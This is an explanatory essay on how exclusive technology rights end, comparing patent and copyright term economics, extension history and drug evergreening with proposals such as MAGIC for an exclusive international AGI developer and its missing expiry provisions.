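# How exclusive technology rights end: fixed terms, renewals and conditions, from patents to an exclusive AGI developer

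## What is an exclusive technology right, and how can it end?

An exclusive right to a technology lets its holder do something with it that the law forbids everyone else to do. Patents are the best-known kind. For some years, only the inventor, or a firm with the inventor's permission, may make and sell the invention. Governments have given similar rights to trading companies, broadcasters, electricity suppliers and telephone companies. Many of these grants specify how they can end, which may be on a set date, through a decision on renewal or after a particular event.

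*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but the term usually means systems that match or outdo people at most kinds of valuable mental work.) MAGIC would run a highly secure facility, and only it could train models using more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model). Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay open to all. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a fuller account of MAGIC written with Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit in mind, sets the limit at about the size of ChatGPT. It also describes a regulated band below that limit, where a company may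 train a model if it first gives regulators positive evidence of safety.

The exclusivity is in effect a ban with one exemption. Each member state would outlaw training above the line and order cloud-computing companies, which almost all AI developers work with, to block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would take no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business purposes. Members would check on one another's enforcement. In the longer run, they would also have to track AI chips through a directory and restrict exports of the chips, their blueprints and the machines that make them. The export controls would target states that stay out or break the rules. The scheme depends on few actors being able to gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. The paper cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that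 fewer than 100 could, and probably about 30. It does not address political feasibility or the necessary legislation.

The paper also doesn't say how the exclusive right would end. It contains no expiry date, no vote on renewal and no condition under which other developers might train above the compute threshold again. It does limit MAGIC itself, which would start with models on a par with existing ones, move to stronger ones only after proving the first safe, and otherwise stop and wait. But these limits govern only how fast MAGIC may go, and rivals stay locked out either way. The threshold would also fall over time, because better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation, so the exclusive right would cover smaller and smaller training runs. Miotti has MAGIC choose the first threshold and revise it, which means the holder would set the scope of its own right.

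A companion text, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), comes closest to providing an exit. Its sixth article lets an international agency lift the moratorium once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would be doing research on such systems, so it would be judging its own readiness. It is also unclear whether lifting the moratorium would open the field to everyone or only let the agency proceed. *Taking control* supports the narrower reading, since it would allow only MAGIC's researchers and world leaders to proceed on such evidence. Under the draft treaty, states would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and a state could withdraw on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events. No article limits how long the treaty lasts.

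MAGIC would rest on a treaty. If that treaty, like the paper, included no way to end the arrangement, the default rules would come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Finke (2026) quotes these rules in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of how limits on AI development might be relaxed. The parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A single party cannot leave a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances offers a way out only under narrow conditions. Finke guesses that an outside state gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members have would qualify. Under these rules, one member that wanted to keep MAGIC could, in law at least, keep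 it going against the wishes of all the others.

### Fixed terms, renewable terms and triggers

If a town council allows only one vendor to sell ice cream in the park, that vendor has an exclusive right and is its *holder*. If the permit ends automatically on 30 September, it has a *fixed term*. If the council decides every autumn whether to give the vendor another season, the term is *renewable*. The council could also let the permit run until the new café by the pond opens. The opening is then a *trigger*, a stated condition that ends or changes the right when met. Nobody knows the date in advance, but anyone can see whether the café has opened.

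Renewals and triggers depend on someone acting, and people often don't. A *default-expire* right ends unless someone acts to keep it, like a prepaid phone card that stops working when the credit runs out unless its owner tops it up. A streaming subscription that charges until the customer cancels is *default-continue*, meaning that the right goes on unless someone acts to end it. It can be hard to tell which rule applies without reading the terms. For example, a vendor's permit that the council "reviews every autumn" may end if the council never holds the review, or it may continue.

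A proposal can also include a number of years that is not a term. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with extinction risk from AI, contains measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The 20 years are the minimum time the protection must hold, and none of the measures is supposed to lapse afterwards.

### Four questions for a drafter

Whether an exclusive right ends after a fixed term or on a trigger, whoever drafts it must also settle what starts the period, what ends it, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides.

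The value of a fixed term depends partly on when it starts. If a patent's clock starts when the inventor files the application rather than on approval, any years of examination and testing reduce the time left for selling. For an AI developer, the possible start dates are much further apart. Ten years from the signing of a treaty might run out before anyone has built AGI. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has two clocks, one of which starts when AGI arrives. Starting the clock then avoids this problem, but someone has to declare that AGI has arrived. Forethought would leave this to an expert committee if necessary.

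Finke grades possible end conditions by several criteria. The two that matter most here are accuracy (whether the condition tracks the actual danger) and verifiability (whether all sides can tell that it has been met). Conditions that do better on one generally do worse on the other. A date scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy, while progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope scores high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. The grades are one author's qualitative judgements, and they concern limits on AI development in general, not a monopoly in particular, but the trade-off seems real. "AI is now safe enough" would be a poor trigger because people could argue about whether it was true, whereas the café leaves nothing to argue about.

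Someone has to decide whether such a condition has been met, and the choice of judge can matter more than the wording. In Miotti's draft treaty, the agency judges its own work. Finke considers a council of experts instead, but sees problems with that too. Governments may weigh mass unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council, or be more or less cautious than it is, and they would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. A large part of a fixed date's appeal is that it needs no judge.

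A trigger with no date is default-continue, whatever its drafters intended, because the right continues until somebody certifies that the condition holds. The usual remedy is a *backstop date*, on which the right ends or the parties renegotiate it, even if the trigger has never occurred.

| Design | What starts the clock? | What stops it? | Who decides? | What happens if nobody decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
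| Fixed term | Filing, grant or signature | A date | Nobody, after the grant | The right ends |
| Renewable term, default-expire | The latest grant | A date, unless the grantor renews | The grantor | The right ends |
| Renewable term, default-continue | The latest grant | A decision to end the right | The grantor | The right goes on |
| Trigger alone | There may be no clock | The stated condition | Whoever certifies the condition | The right goes on |
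| Trigger with backstop date | The grant, or a later event | The condition or the date, whichever comes first | Whoever certifies the condition; nobody, for the date | The right ends or comes up for renegotiation on the backstop date |
| MAGIC, as proposed in 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The right goes on |

A right with a renewable term may last longer than the table suggests, because its duration depends on how often the grantor refuses to renew it.

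### Rewarding invention and preventing a race

Patents and MAGIC both exclude competitors, but for different reasons, which affects every comparison between them. A patent rewards invention. Rivals can often copy a drug for far less than it cost to develop, so fewer firms would develop drugs without some protection. The public grants exclusivity in exchange for the invention. Once the inventor has earned enough to make the effort worthwhile, further years of exclusivity mostly keep prices up, so the terms of the grant include an end to the right.

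MAGIC's proposers want its monopoly to reduce danger by preventing a race, not to reward anyone. Finke describes the race as one between developers who wish, or claim to wish, to go slower and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. A sole developer would not face that pressure. Forethought argues on this ground for "at least a short-term monopoly", because a sole developer could stop work for some months at a critical stage, which Forethought thinks might be very valuable. It could also favour less dangerous uses of AI and more easily protect its models from theft. This case for exclusivity holds as long as an unchecked race would be dangerous. An economist can try to estimate how many years of exclusivity are enough of a reward, but nobody can calculate in a similar way how long the danger will last, because its end depends on research that nobody has done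 yet.

Patents and MAGIC's exclusivity would also differ in what competitors know when the right ends. A patent holder has to publish how the invention works, so competitors can use it once the term is over. MAGIC's scientists, by contrast, would sign strict non-disclosure agreements and non-compete clauses, and MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it even with member states. If its exclusivity lapsed, other developers would be allowed to train very large models but might know little of what MAGIC had learned about doing so safely, because an expiry clause alone would not make MAGIC share it.

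Some people who worry about the race don't accept that a single developer is the answer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list a joint global project among the alternatives but prefer a halt for everybody, potentially for decades, because nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, argued for prohibition again last month in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. A ban on everyone raises many of the same questions about dates and conditions as an exclusive right, but it gives no one a privilege to defend when it is due to end.

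Some plans for multinational AI development claim no exclusivity. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but too little to keep up alone. These countries would pool chips, researchers and data to build frontier models, so that they depend less on American and Chinese ones. According to the paper, the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be worth having. Nothing in the plan stops outsiders from training their own models, so there is no exclusive right to expire, though members may one day have to decide whether to keep funding the partnership.

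### Ending too early and ending too late

An end provision can end a right too early or too late. If a patent ends too early, inventors earn too little and produce fewer inventions, and if it ends too late, the public overpays and others must wait longer to build on the invention. Both errors do harm, but legislators can tolerate a patent term that is wrong by some years.

If an exclusive AI developer loses its position too early, the race starts again with the danger unsolved, and it may start even before the end date. Finke points out that developers who are sure a limit will not be renewed can use its last stretch to prepare to expand, and that a known expiry gives interested parties a fixed date to lobby around. Conditions are open to the same pressure. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy a condition's wording regardless of its intent, and an actor who liked the restrictions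 might use resources to keep them in place after safe development had become possible.

Ending the monopoly too late also does harm. People miss any benefits other developers would have brought. Forethought favours a monopoly, but lists concentration of power, abuse of power and reduced innovation among the risks of centralising development. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre. This is a problem for any rule that keeps the monopoly in place until AI is safe, because the monopoly might delay that progress.

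The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. If the right ends too early and several developers get AGI, a later vote cannot restore exclusivity in any useful sense. A right that has run too long looks easier to correct, since the members could end it the following year. But Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state, and by then the members might struggle to enforce an ending they had not written down at the start.

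## How long should a fixed term last?

Most economic research on how long a fixed term should last is about patents. The economist William Nordhaus set out the standard model in his 1969 book *Invention, Growth, and Welfare*. In his model, a longer term brings more inventions, but the public waits longer for competitive prices. The best term is the one at which the benefit to society of one more year would equal the harm.

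### Nordhaus's trade-off

In the original version, a firm decides how much to spend on research that lowers its production costs. The longer the patent lasts, the longer the firm keeps the savings to itself, so the more it spends. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate this as a choice among possible projects. A firm takes on a project if

chance of success × years of monopoly × yearly profit ≥ cost of the research

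The monopoly lasts for the patent term or the invention's useful life, whichever is shorter. To keep the calculation simple, Budish and colleagues assume that yearly profits grow at the interest rate, so a year's profit is worth the same today whenever it comes.

Suppose a project costs $100 million, has an even chance of success, and would earn $12 million a year if it succeeded. Under a 15-year term the firm can expect $90 million, so it doesn't go ahead. Under a 20-year term it can expect $120 million, so it does. A second project has the same prospects but costs only $40 million, and the firm would do it even under a seven-year term. Lengthening the term from 15 years to 20 therefore gives society a chance at the first invention, but if the second project succeeds, buyers also pay monopoly prices for five more years on an invention they would have had anyway.

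The cost that matters in the model is deadweight loss, which arises when people would pay more than a drug costs to make but go without it because the monopoly price is too high. Nobody gains what these people lose, whereas when a buyer pays $50 too much for the drug, the firm gains that $50 and society as a whole is no poorer.

An extra year of patent protection is worth adding if the inventions it prompts are worth more than the deadweight loss it causes on all the others. The best term therefore differs between industries. If firms would write most software without patents but would not develop most drugs without them, drugs should have the longer term. The best term also depends on market size. *IP and Market Size* (2016) argues that protection should get shorter as markets grow. In a large market, firms will produce many ideas anyway, so society does better to give up a few marginal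 ones in exchange for less monopoly on the rest.

Nordhaus's model also assumes that competitors wipe out the inventor's profit once a patent expires, or if there never was one. In *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (2014), F. M. Scherer argues that innovators often have other defences against imitators, such as a head start, costs that fall with experience, and a good reputation. When he added these to a simulation, firms could expect enough profit to justify the research far more often than not. The exceptions were mostly in small markets and where imitators took customers very quickly. If he is right, a long patent term rewards many inventors who didn't need it.

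### Why later years add little

Most investors would rather have a dollar now than in 25 years. If an invention earns the same profit every year and the interest rate is *r*, a term of *T* years captures this share of what a perpetual monopoly would be worth today:

1 − e^(−rT)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At 5% interest, a 20-year term has rT = 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it captures 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

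| Term | 5% interest | 10% interest | 5% interest, profits growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 63% | 18% |
| 20 years | 63% | 86% | 33% |
| 30 years | 78% | 95% | 45% |
| 50 years | 92% | 99% | 63% |

At 10% interest, extending a patent from 20 years to 30 makes it worth only about a tenth more. The inventor has to decide whether to do the research before any of this money arrives, so the extra ten years have little effect on the decision. The risk of obsolescence has much the same effect as interest. If interest is 5% and an invention has a 5% chance each year of being overtaken by something better, its future profits are discounted at roughly 10% a year.

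Discounting favors short terms only if firms discount the future more heavily than the public does. The public also discounts the future, so monopoly prices in year 25 are a smaller burden, seen from today, than monopoly prices in year 5. If both discount at the same rate, the extra reward and the extra harm from a longer term shrink together. But if a firm discounts at 10% and the public at 5%, extending the term from 20 years to 30 raises the firm's reward by about 10% and the public's loss from monopoly pricing by about 23%.

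As the last column of the table shows, later years keep much more of their value when profits grow, because they are effectively discounted at the interest rate minus the growth rate. If profits grow as fast as the interest rate, as in Budish and colleagues' simplified version, year 30 is worth as much to the holder as year 1. The familiar claim that later years hardly matter therefore depends on profits growing slowly or not at all, which may be true of a cholesterol drug but not of a technology whose uses are still multiplying.

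The model also holds the date of the invention fixed. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* drops that assumption. Suppose firms would make an invention in 2040 under a ten-year term, so the patent would run out in 2050. If a 15-year term led them to invent it in 2033, the patent would run out in 2048, and the public would get both the invention and the competition sooner. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* shows that a longer term can do this only up to a certain length, after which the usual trade-off returns. Very short terms may therefore be bad even for people who want monopolies to end early.

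### Long and narrow, or short and broad?

A patent has breadth as well as length. A broad patent on a folding bicycle might cover any bicycle that folds, while a narrow one might cover only a particular hinge. Since a broader patent earns more each year, a legislature can give an inventor the same reward through a long, narrow patent or a short, broad one.

Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, give conditions under which the best patent lasts forever and is just broad enough to provide the required reward. They in effect treat breadth as the price the holder can charge, and their result depends on harm rising faster than profit as the price goes up. Suppose 100 people would buy a product sold at cost, and each dollar added to the price loses one buyer. The most profitable mark-up is $50, which brings in $2,500 a year and causes $1,250 of deadweight loss. Half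 that mark-up brings in $1,875, three-quarters as much, but causes about $313 of deadweight loss, a quarter as much. At 5% interest, the holder would need 37 years at the lower price to earn what 20 years at the higher price would bring, and society would lose a third as much over the whole term.

Klemperer (1990), in *How Broad Should the Scope of Patent Protection Be?*, finds that either short, broad patents or long, narrow ones can be best, depending on what buyers do when they avoid the patented product. Some switch to a cheaper, unpatented version that they like less. A broad patent reduces this waste because unpatented versions must differ so much from the original that few people want them. Others stop buying that kind of product altogether, and a broad patent makes this worse because it lets the holder charge more. Short, broad patents therefore do better when most of the harm comes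 from switching, and long, narrow ones do better when most of it comes from people going without.

In both of these arguments, rivals can do little but wait for the patent to expire. Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, assumes they can also "invent around" it by paying to develop a different product that does the same job without infringing. Suppose this costs a rival $30 million and earns it $3 million a year until the patent expires and everyone can copy the original. Ignoring interest, the rival breaks even at ten years. It will therefore wait if the patent has eight years left, but go ahead if it has 18, in which case the patent holder loses part of its market and society pays twice for much the same invention. A longer patent may therefore add nothing to the inventor's incentive. Gallini concludes that patents should be short enough to discourage such imitation.

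The best term also depends on how much buyers would gain from competition. Denicolò (1996) considers many firms racing for the same patent and finds that short, broad patents are more likely to be best when competition in the product market works badly, because shutting rivals out for a while then does less harm.

The disagreement over length is therefore largely about the facts of a particular market. Gilbert and Shapiro's case for very long rights depends on the holder having little power over prices throughout the term. The case is much weaker where rivals can get around the right at a cost, or where the right is broad.

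All these models derive one rule for a whole class of inventions. In *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, Fred Arditti (1966) proposed replacing the standard term with a variable one that would give each inventor only the return needed to start the project. This would avoid overpaying for cheap inventions and underpaying for expensive ones. But someone would have to know in advance what each project would cost and earn, and the applicant, who knows best, has an incentive to exaggerate the cost.

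### When the clock starts

American patents last 20 years from the filing date. Drug companies almost always file before testing a drug on patients, because a competitor might otherwise file first. Clinical trials therefore use up part of the 20 years.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for the effects of this in cancer research. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. Researchers can get that evidence quickly when patients are likely to die soon, but they have to wait longer when patients are healthier. A private company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for an early stage of the disease.

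A firm that filed for a patent at the start of each trial would have had 17 protected years left after the first and two after the second. With 5% interest and equal profits each year, the longer trial would cut the value of the monopoly by 92%. The extra 15-year wait would reduce the drug's total value to society by only about 53%, because people would go on using it after the patent ended. A fixed term therefore discourages firms from slow projects much more than the loss to society justifies.

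To see whether this happens in practice, Budish and colleagues divided cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups and compared patients' survival rates with the number of trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localized cancers, with a rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a ten-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

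This pattern doesn't prove much by itself, since there might be fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers. Blood cancers provide a check. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators often accept blood-cell counts and similar measures in place of survival, so even trials with healthier patients can be short. If a lack of ideas or demand explained the pattern, it should appear among blood cancers too, but blood cancers with high survival rates had no shortage of trials. Blood cancers as a whole had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short in any case, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

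But a government that cared only about patients would also prefer quicker projects, so Budish and colleagues compared public with private trials. Where the survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted longer than 20 years, and all were publicly funded except six whose recorded dates look like typing errors. The six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer fit the same pattern, since each either relied on a substitute measure that gave results sooner than survival or won approval through publicly funded trials.

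The harm from long trials seems large, though it is hard to measure. By the paper's estimate, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials. At $100,000 per year of life, that loss is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate covers all the harm from long trials, including patients getting new drugs later, so it does not isolate the effect of the patent clock.

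The study also cannot separate the effect of the patent term from that of ordinary corporate impatience. An impatient firm would avoid an 18-year trial even if its patent lasted for ever. Starting the term when a drug reaches the market would therefore remove only the part of the problem that patents cause. In the paper's model, this is still better than starting it at filing. Under some strong assumptions, it would be better still to give the slowest projects the longest protection after they reach the market. American law has moved partway towards this. A 2010 statute gives certain biological drugs 12 years of exclusivity from approval, and an older one restores part of the time that some drugs spend in trials.

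### How little theory had to do with 20 years

Governments had been setting patent terms for centuries before Nordhaus offered a way to calculate one. The present American term owes much to trade diplomacy, since the United States adjusted its term under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Industrial policy also helped strengthen patents. Gallini (2002) describes American reforms meant to stimulate innovation, which people thought had lagged behind that of other industrial countries in the 1970s. Nordhaus's trade-off could support such reforms, because it gives a reason why stronger patents might encourage research, but a legislature could not use it to choose 20 years over 15 or 25.

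Choosing the best length for a fixed term requires knowing how much more research firms do when the term gets a year longer. Budish and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this question. Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter studied Japan's 1988 reforms and found no sign that stronger patents led Japanese firms to do more research. Yi Qian's study of drug patents in 26 countries and Josh Lerner's study of 60 countries over 150 years also found no measurable rise in domestic research.

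The patent term may still affect research despite these results. A drug company in a small country sells to the whole world, so a few more years of protection at home may make little difference to its plans. If a large country lengthens its term, some of the extra research may happen abroad, where a study of domestic firms would miss it.

The change under TRIPS gave researchers a better chance to measure the effect, and David Abrams used it to reach a very different answer. He estimated that 114 extra days of protection raised patent filings by 21%, which would mean 66% more filings for a full extra year. That is hard to believe, and Abrams conceded that much or all of the increase might come from applicants moving their filing dates to benefit from the new rules. People can also file more patents without doing more research. Budish and colleagues derive a lower figure from their work on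 cancer trials, 7% to 24% more research for each extra year of protection. But this holds only if shorter trials encourage research solely by leaving firms more time under patent, which they call a very strong assumption.

A legislature that relied on the low end of that range would set a very different term from one that relied on Abrams's figure. Nobody has shown that the standard 20-year term is roughly right, though it may be.

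### From patents to a safety monopoly

If private investors financed an exclusive AGI developer such as MAGIC, they would also discount distant profits, so a drafter could doubt a claim that they needed 50 years of exclusivity rather than 20. The claim would be more plausible if they expected profits from AI to grow about as fast as the interest rate, because the later years would then make up much of the investment's value.

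The breadth of MAGIC's exclusivity would depend on its compute threshold. Outsiders could invent around that threshold by finding ways to train more capable models with less computation, and on Gallini's reasoning they would try harder the longer they expected the exclusivity to last. The threshold would fall in response, so a long term would bring an ever wider ban. The case for long, narrow patents gives little support to that combination.

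The most useful lesson may be about when the term should start. If a treaty gave MAGIC ten years from signature, spending seven of them testing its first powerful system would leave three before rivals could return, while spending only two would leave eight. The treaty would penalise the caution it was meant to make possible, much as the patent term penalises an 18-year cancer trial. Starting the term when the system is ready would remove this pressure. That is fairly easy to arrange with drugs, because everyone can see when a regulator approves one. AGI has no such event, so a holder could prolong its exclusivity by delaying the announcement that its system is ready.

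The benefit side of Nordhaus's formula, the extra inventions that a monopoly encourages, doesn't carry over. Governments can fund research in other ways. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, note that prizes and research contracts are already common in the United States. If member states paid for MAGIC's work from their own budgets, exclusivity would encourage no extra research, and the formula would give a best term of zero years.

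Any longer term would have to be justified by the danger it prevents. Another year of exclusivity would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from a race by more than the harm it did through lost competition and concentrated power. Unlike the benefits of a patent, these benefits need not shrink with each added year. If the most dangerous systems arrive late, the 25th year could matter far more than the fifth, and a 20-year term borrowed from patent law might end the monopoly just before it was needed most.

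## Why do holders of expiring rights get extensions?

A well-chosen term is of little use if the holder can get the end date postponed. Some holders have asked the legislature for a new law, and others have applied under existing rules that restore lost time. Drug companies have also let a patent expire and relied on newer patents covering much the same product.

### A new law for an old right

On 5 January 1769 James Watt received a patent on a way to make steam engines use less fuel. Like other British patents of the time, it was to last 14 years. In February 1775, with nearly eight years left, Watt petitioned Parliament for a longer term. He claimed that he had earned too little from the invention and needed more money to improve it. Three months later Parliament passed an Act that extended his exclusive right to 1800, for a total of 31 years.

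Edmund Burke opposed Watt's bill, most likely on behalf of his constituents in Bristol, but in the same session he helped his friend Richard Champion extend a patent on porcelain. Many histories describe the Act as a defeat for Burke and say he fought it in Parliament as an enemy of monopoly, but *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt* (Johnson, 2016) finds no evidence that he spoke on the bill at all. General Conway, one of only two members on record as speaking against it, obtained an extension of his own patent 20 years later.

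Watt's bill met little organised resistance. A Mr Blakey petitioned against it and was due to put his case through a lawyer, but suddenly withdrew. Burke complained that the bill then moved forward "almost unknown to most in the house", particularly to members from the mining counties, where many of the engine's likely buyers were. The Commons rejected an amendment that would have made Watt let others use the engine under a kind of compulsory licence, and passed the bill without a recorded vote. Watt still found the process expensive and worrying, and told his father that he could never have managed it without "many friends of great interest".

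Watt had a reasonable case for more time. He had sold few engines by 1775, so a longer term could still affect how much he and his partner, Matthew Boulton, invested. They had built more than 500 by 1800, though nobody can know how many they or their competitors would have built if the patent had ended in 1783.

This argument doesn't work for the American copyright extension of 1998, which added 20 years to copyrights on existing works. George Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue* dates from 1924, when a copyright could last at most 56 years, so its copyright was due to expire in 1980. In 1976 Congress raised the limit for existing works to 75 years, which postponed the expiry to 1999. In 1998 it raised the limit again, to 95 years, which postponed the expiry to 2019. Between 1962 and 1974 Congress had also passed nine short extensions, which kept old copyrights from expiring until the 1976 reform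 was ready.

In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Congress may extend existing copyrights. The US Constitution allows Congress to grant copyrights and patents only "for limited Times". The challengers, people and businesses that relied on works with expired copyrights, accepted the new term for future works but argued that Congress could not change the date it had set for an existing copyright to expire. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "limited" means kept within bounds rather than fixed. She also noted that Congress had applied longer terms to existing works in 1831, 1909 and 1976, and had extended several individual patents in the early nineteenth century, including one whose extension was signed by President James Madison, who had drafted the words "limited Times".

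The challengers also warned that Congress could make copyrights last forever by adding one limited term after another. The appeals court replied that Congress was not doing this, and the Supreme Court also saw no attempt to evade the limit. On this reasoning, a copyright can be extended repeatedly as long as each new term has an end.

### Why legislatures agree

Dissenting in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), Justice Stephen Breyer asked who would pay for a 20-year copyright extension. Only about 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old still earned anything, but together they brought in about $400 million a year, or about $1.40 per American if Americans had paid all of it. A music publisher with a large share of the royalties had good reason to pay for lobbyists, but hardly any listener had reason to write to Congress.

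Much of the harm was also hard to see. The other 98% of these works earned nothing, but anyone who wanted to reproduce one still had to find the owner and ask. The builders of one digital archive on the American South spent about a dozen hours per work getting permission. People who might have used a photograph or song ten years later could hardly organise against the bill in 1998, because most did not yet know they would want it.

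Copyright holders also had some respectable arguments. In 1993 the European Union required its members to protect works for 70 years after the author's death, and to deny the longer term to works from countries that did not offer the same. Without an extension, American authors would have had less protection in Europe than European ones. Representative Huntington made an argument from fairness in the 1831 debate, saying it would be unjust if an author who had sold a work a week before the new law did worse than one who sold it the day after. If legislators accept this argument, they have to extend existing copyrights whenever they lengthen the term for future works.

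Requests for extensions meet resistance when someone else has a lot to lose. Josiah Wedgwood, who made competing porcelain, petitioned against Champion's extension, and the Commons held three recorded votes on it. The extension passed anyway, with the help of several dukes and earls. In 1774, the London booksellers asked for 14 more years of copyright. The Commons agreed, but the Lords rejected the bill at first reading.

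The legislature also has trouble keeping a promise to the public. In 1909 Congress limited copyrights to 56 years, but it could not stop a later Congress from extending them. A later Congress can also shorten future terms, but if it shortens an existing one, the holder can claim a loss of property and may have the money to sue. If it extends one, no member of the public loses anything they already own.

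### Giving back lost time

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets American drug companies recover some of the patent time they lose to testing and review, without a new law each time. A company can have a patent extended by half the time it spent on clinical trials after receiving the patent, plus all the time the regulator took to review the results. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent protection after approval.

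European countries use *supplementary protection certificates*, which take effect when the patent ends. A certificate lasts for the time from the patent application to the drug's first approval, minus five years. The basic maximum is again five years (*The impact of an ‘evergreening’ strategy nearing patent expiration*, a Dutch study of the cancer drug trastuzumab).

Suppose that a company applies for a patent in 2005, has it by the time trials begin in 2009, and waits one year for approval after the trials end. If American and European regulators approve the drug in the same year, the rules give these dates:

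| Length of trials | Approval | Original patent ends | US extension ends | European certificate ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2012 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 8 years | 2018 | 2025 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 12 years | 2022 | 2025 | 2030 | 2030 |

The drug with the shortest trials would qualify for two extra years in the United States, but the 14-year limit reduces this to one. The drug with the longest trials would qualify for seven but gets only five, which raises its protected sales from three years under the original patent to eight. The rule therefore reduces but does not remove the penalty for slow research that Budish and colleagues found.

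Such a rule leaves much less room for political influence than a private Act like Watt's. Competitors can work out the new date, and the caps set the latest possible date. But companies can still plan around the rule. Feldman (2018), in *May your drug price be evergreen*, notes that some had two applications for a single product approved on the same day so that they could extend a different patent for each. Lyrica, a drug for nerve pain, is one example.

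A company that tests a drug in children can also add six months to all its listed patents and exclusivities for the drug's active ingredient. Patent holders in every industry can recover time lost to delays at the US Patent Office. According to 2011 figures that Feldman cites, about 80% of patents gained time this way, and the average gain was about 600 days.

### New patents on old drugs

Faunce and Lexchin (2007) explain in *'Linkage' pharmaceutical evergreening in Canada and Australia* that evergreening usually refers to the tactical use of patents on such things as a drug's new uses, delivery systems and even packaging. It does not extend the patent on the active ingredient itself.

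One of Feldman's examples is the cholesterol drug TriCor, which Abbott and Fournier sold as a capsule. Shortly after the generic manufacturer Teva applied to sell a copy, Abbott and Fournier began selling a tablet. Changing the product can help the brand-name company because American generics reach most of their customers through pharmacists, who substitute them for the brand-name drug. In most states, pharmacists cannot do this if the dosage or strength differs. If the company gets doctors to prescribe a new version with a different strength before the generic arrives, the generic will match a product that few people still use.

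To find out how common such additions are, Feldman used the Orange Book, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of approved drugs with their patents and *exclusivities*. Exclusivities are periods when the FDA holds back competitors, whether or not there is a patent. Her team went through every monthly supplement from 2005 to 2015 by hand, almost 4,000 pages, and compared each new entry with the earlier ones. They left out entries that only corrected mistakes or were unclear. The study covered 3,372 small-molecule drugs, which are simpler than biologics and made by chemical synthesis. It did not cover biologics, which manufacturers grow in living cells, because the FDA published no comparable patent list for them.

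Of the drugs that gained new patents, 78% were existing drugs. Almost 40% of the drugs in the study gained a patent, an exclusivity or some other relevant change. Of those, 80% did so more than once, and about half did so at least four times. The number of patents added each year rose from 349 in 2005 to 723 in 2015.

An added patent doesn't always prolong a drug's protection, because it may expire before the patents already listed. For 106 best-selling drugs, Feldman therefore also looked at the date when the last of each drug's original protections would expire, which she calls the "protection cliff". More than 70% of the drugs later gained protection that lasted beyond that date, and more than half did so more than once.

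These figures could be too low because Feldman counted each new drug application as a separate drug. If a company filed a new application for a tablet version of its capsule, the tablet's first patents would not count as an extension of the capsule's protection. The figures could also be too high because she generally treated patents as original only if they were listed by the end of the second month after the month of approval. A patent that the company had applied for years earlier would count as an addition if the Patent Office granted it after that deadline.

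The larger problem is that the Orange Book records claims to protection, not when generics went on sale. As Feldman acknowledges, competitors may overturn a weak patent or work around it. If the patent covers only one use of a drug, for example, a generic company may be able to leave that use off its label. The law also encourages challenges by giving the first generic company to defeat a patent 180 days of exclusivity. Feldman's figures are good evidence that companies routinely seek later end dates, but they do not measure how many extra years of monopoly buyers paid for.

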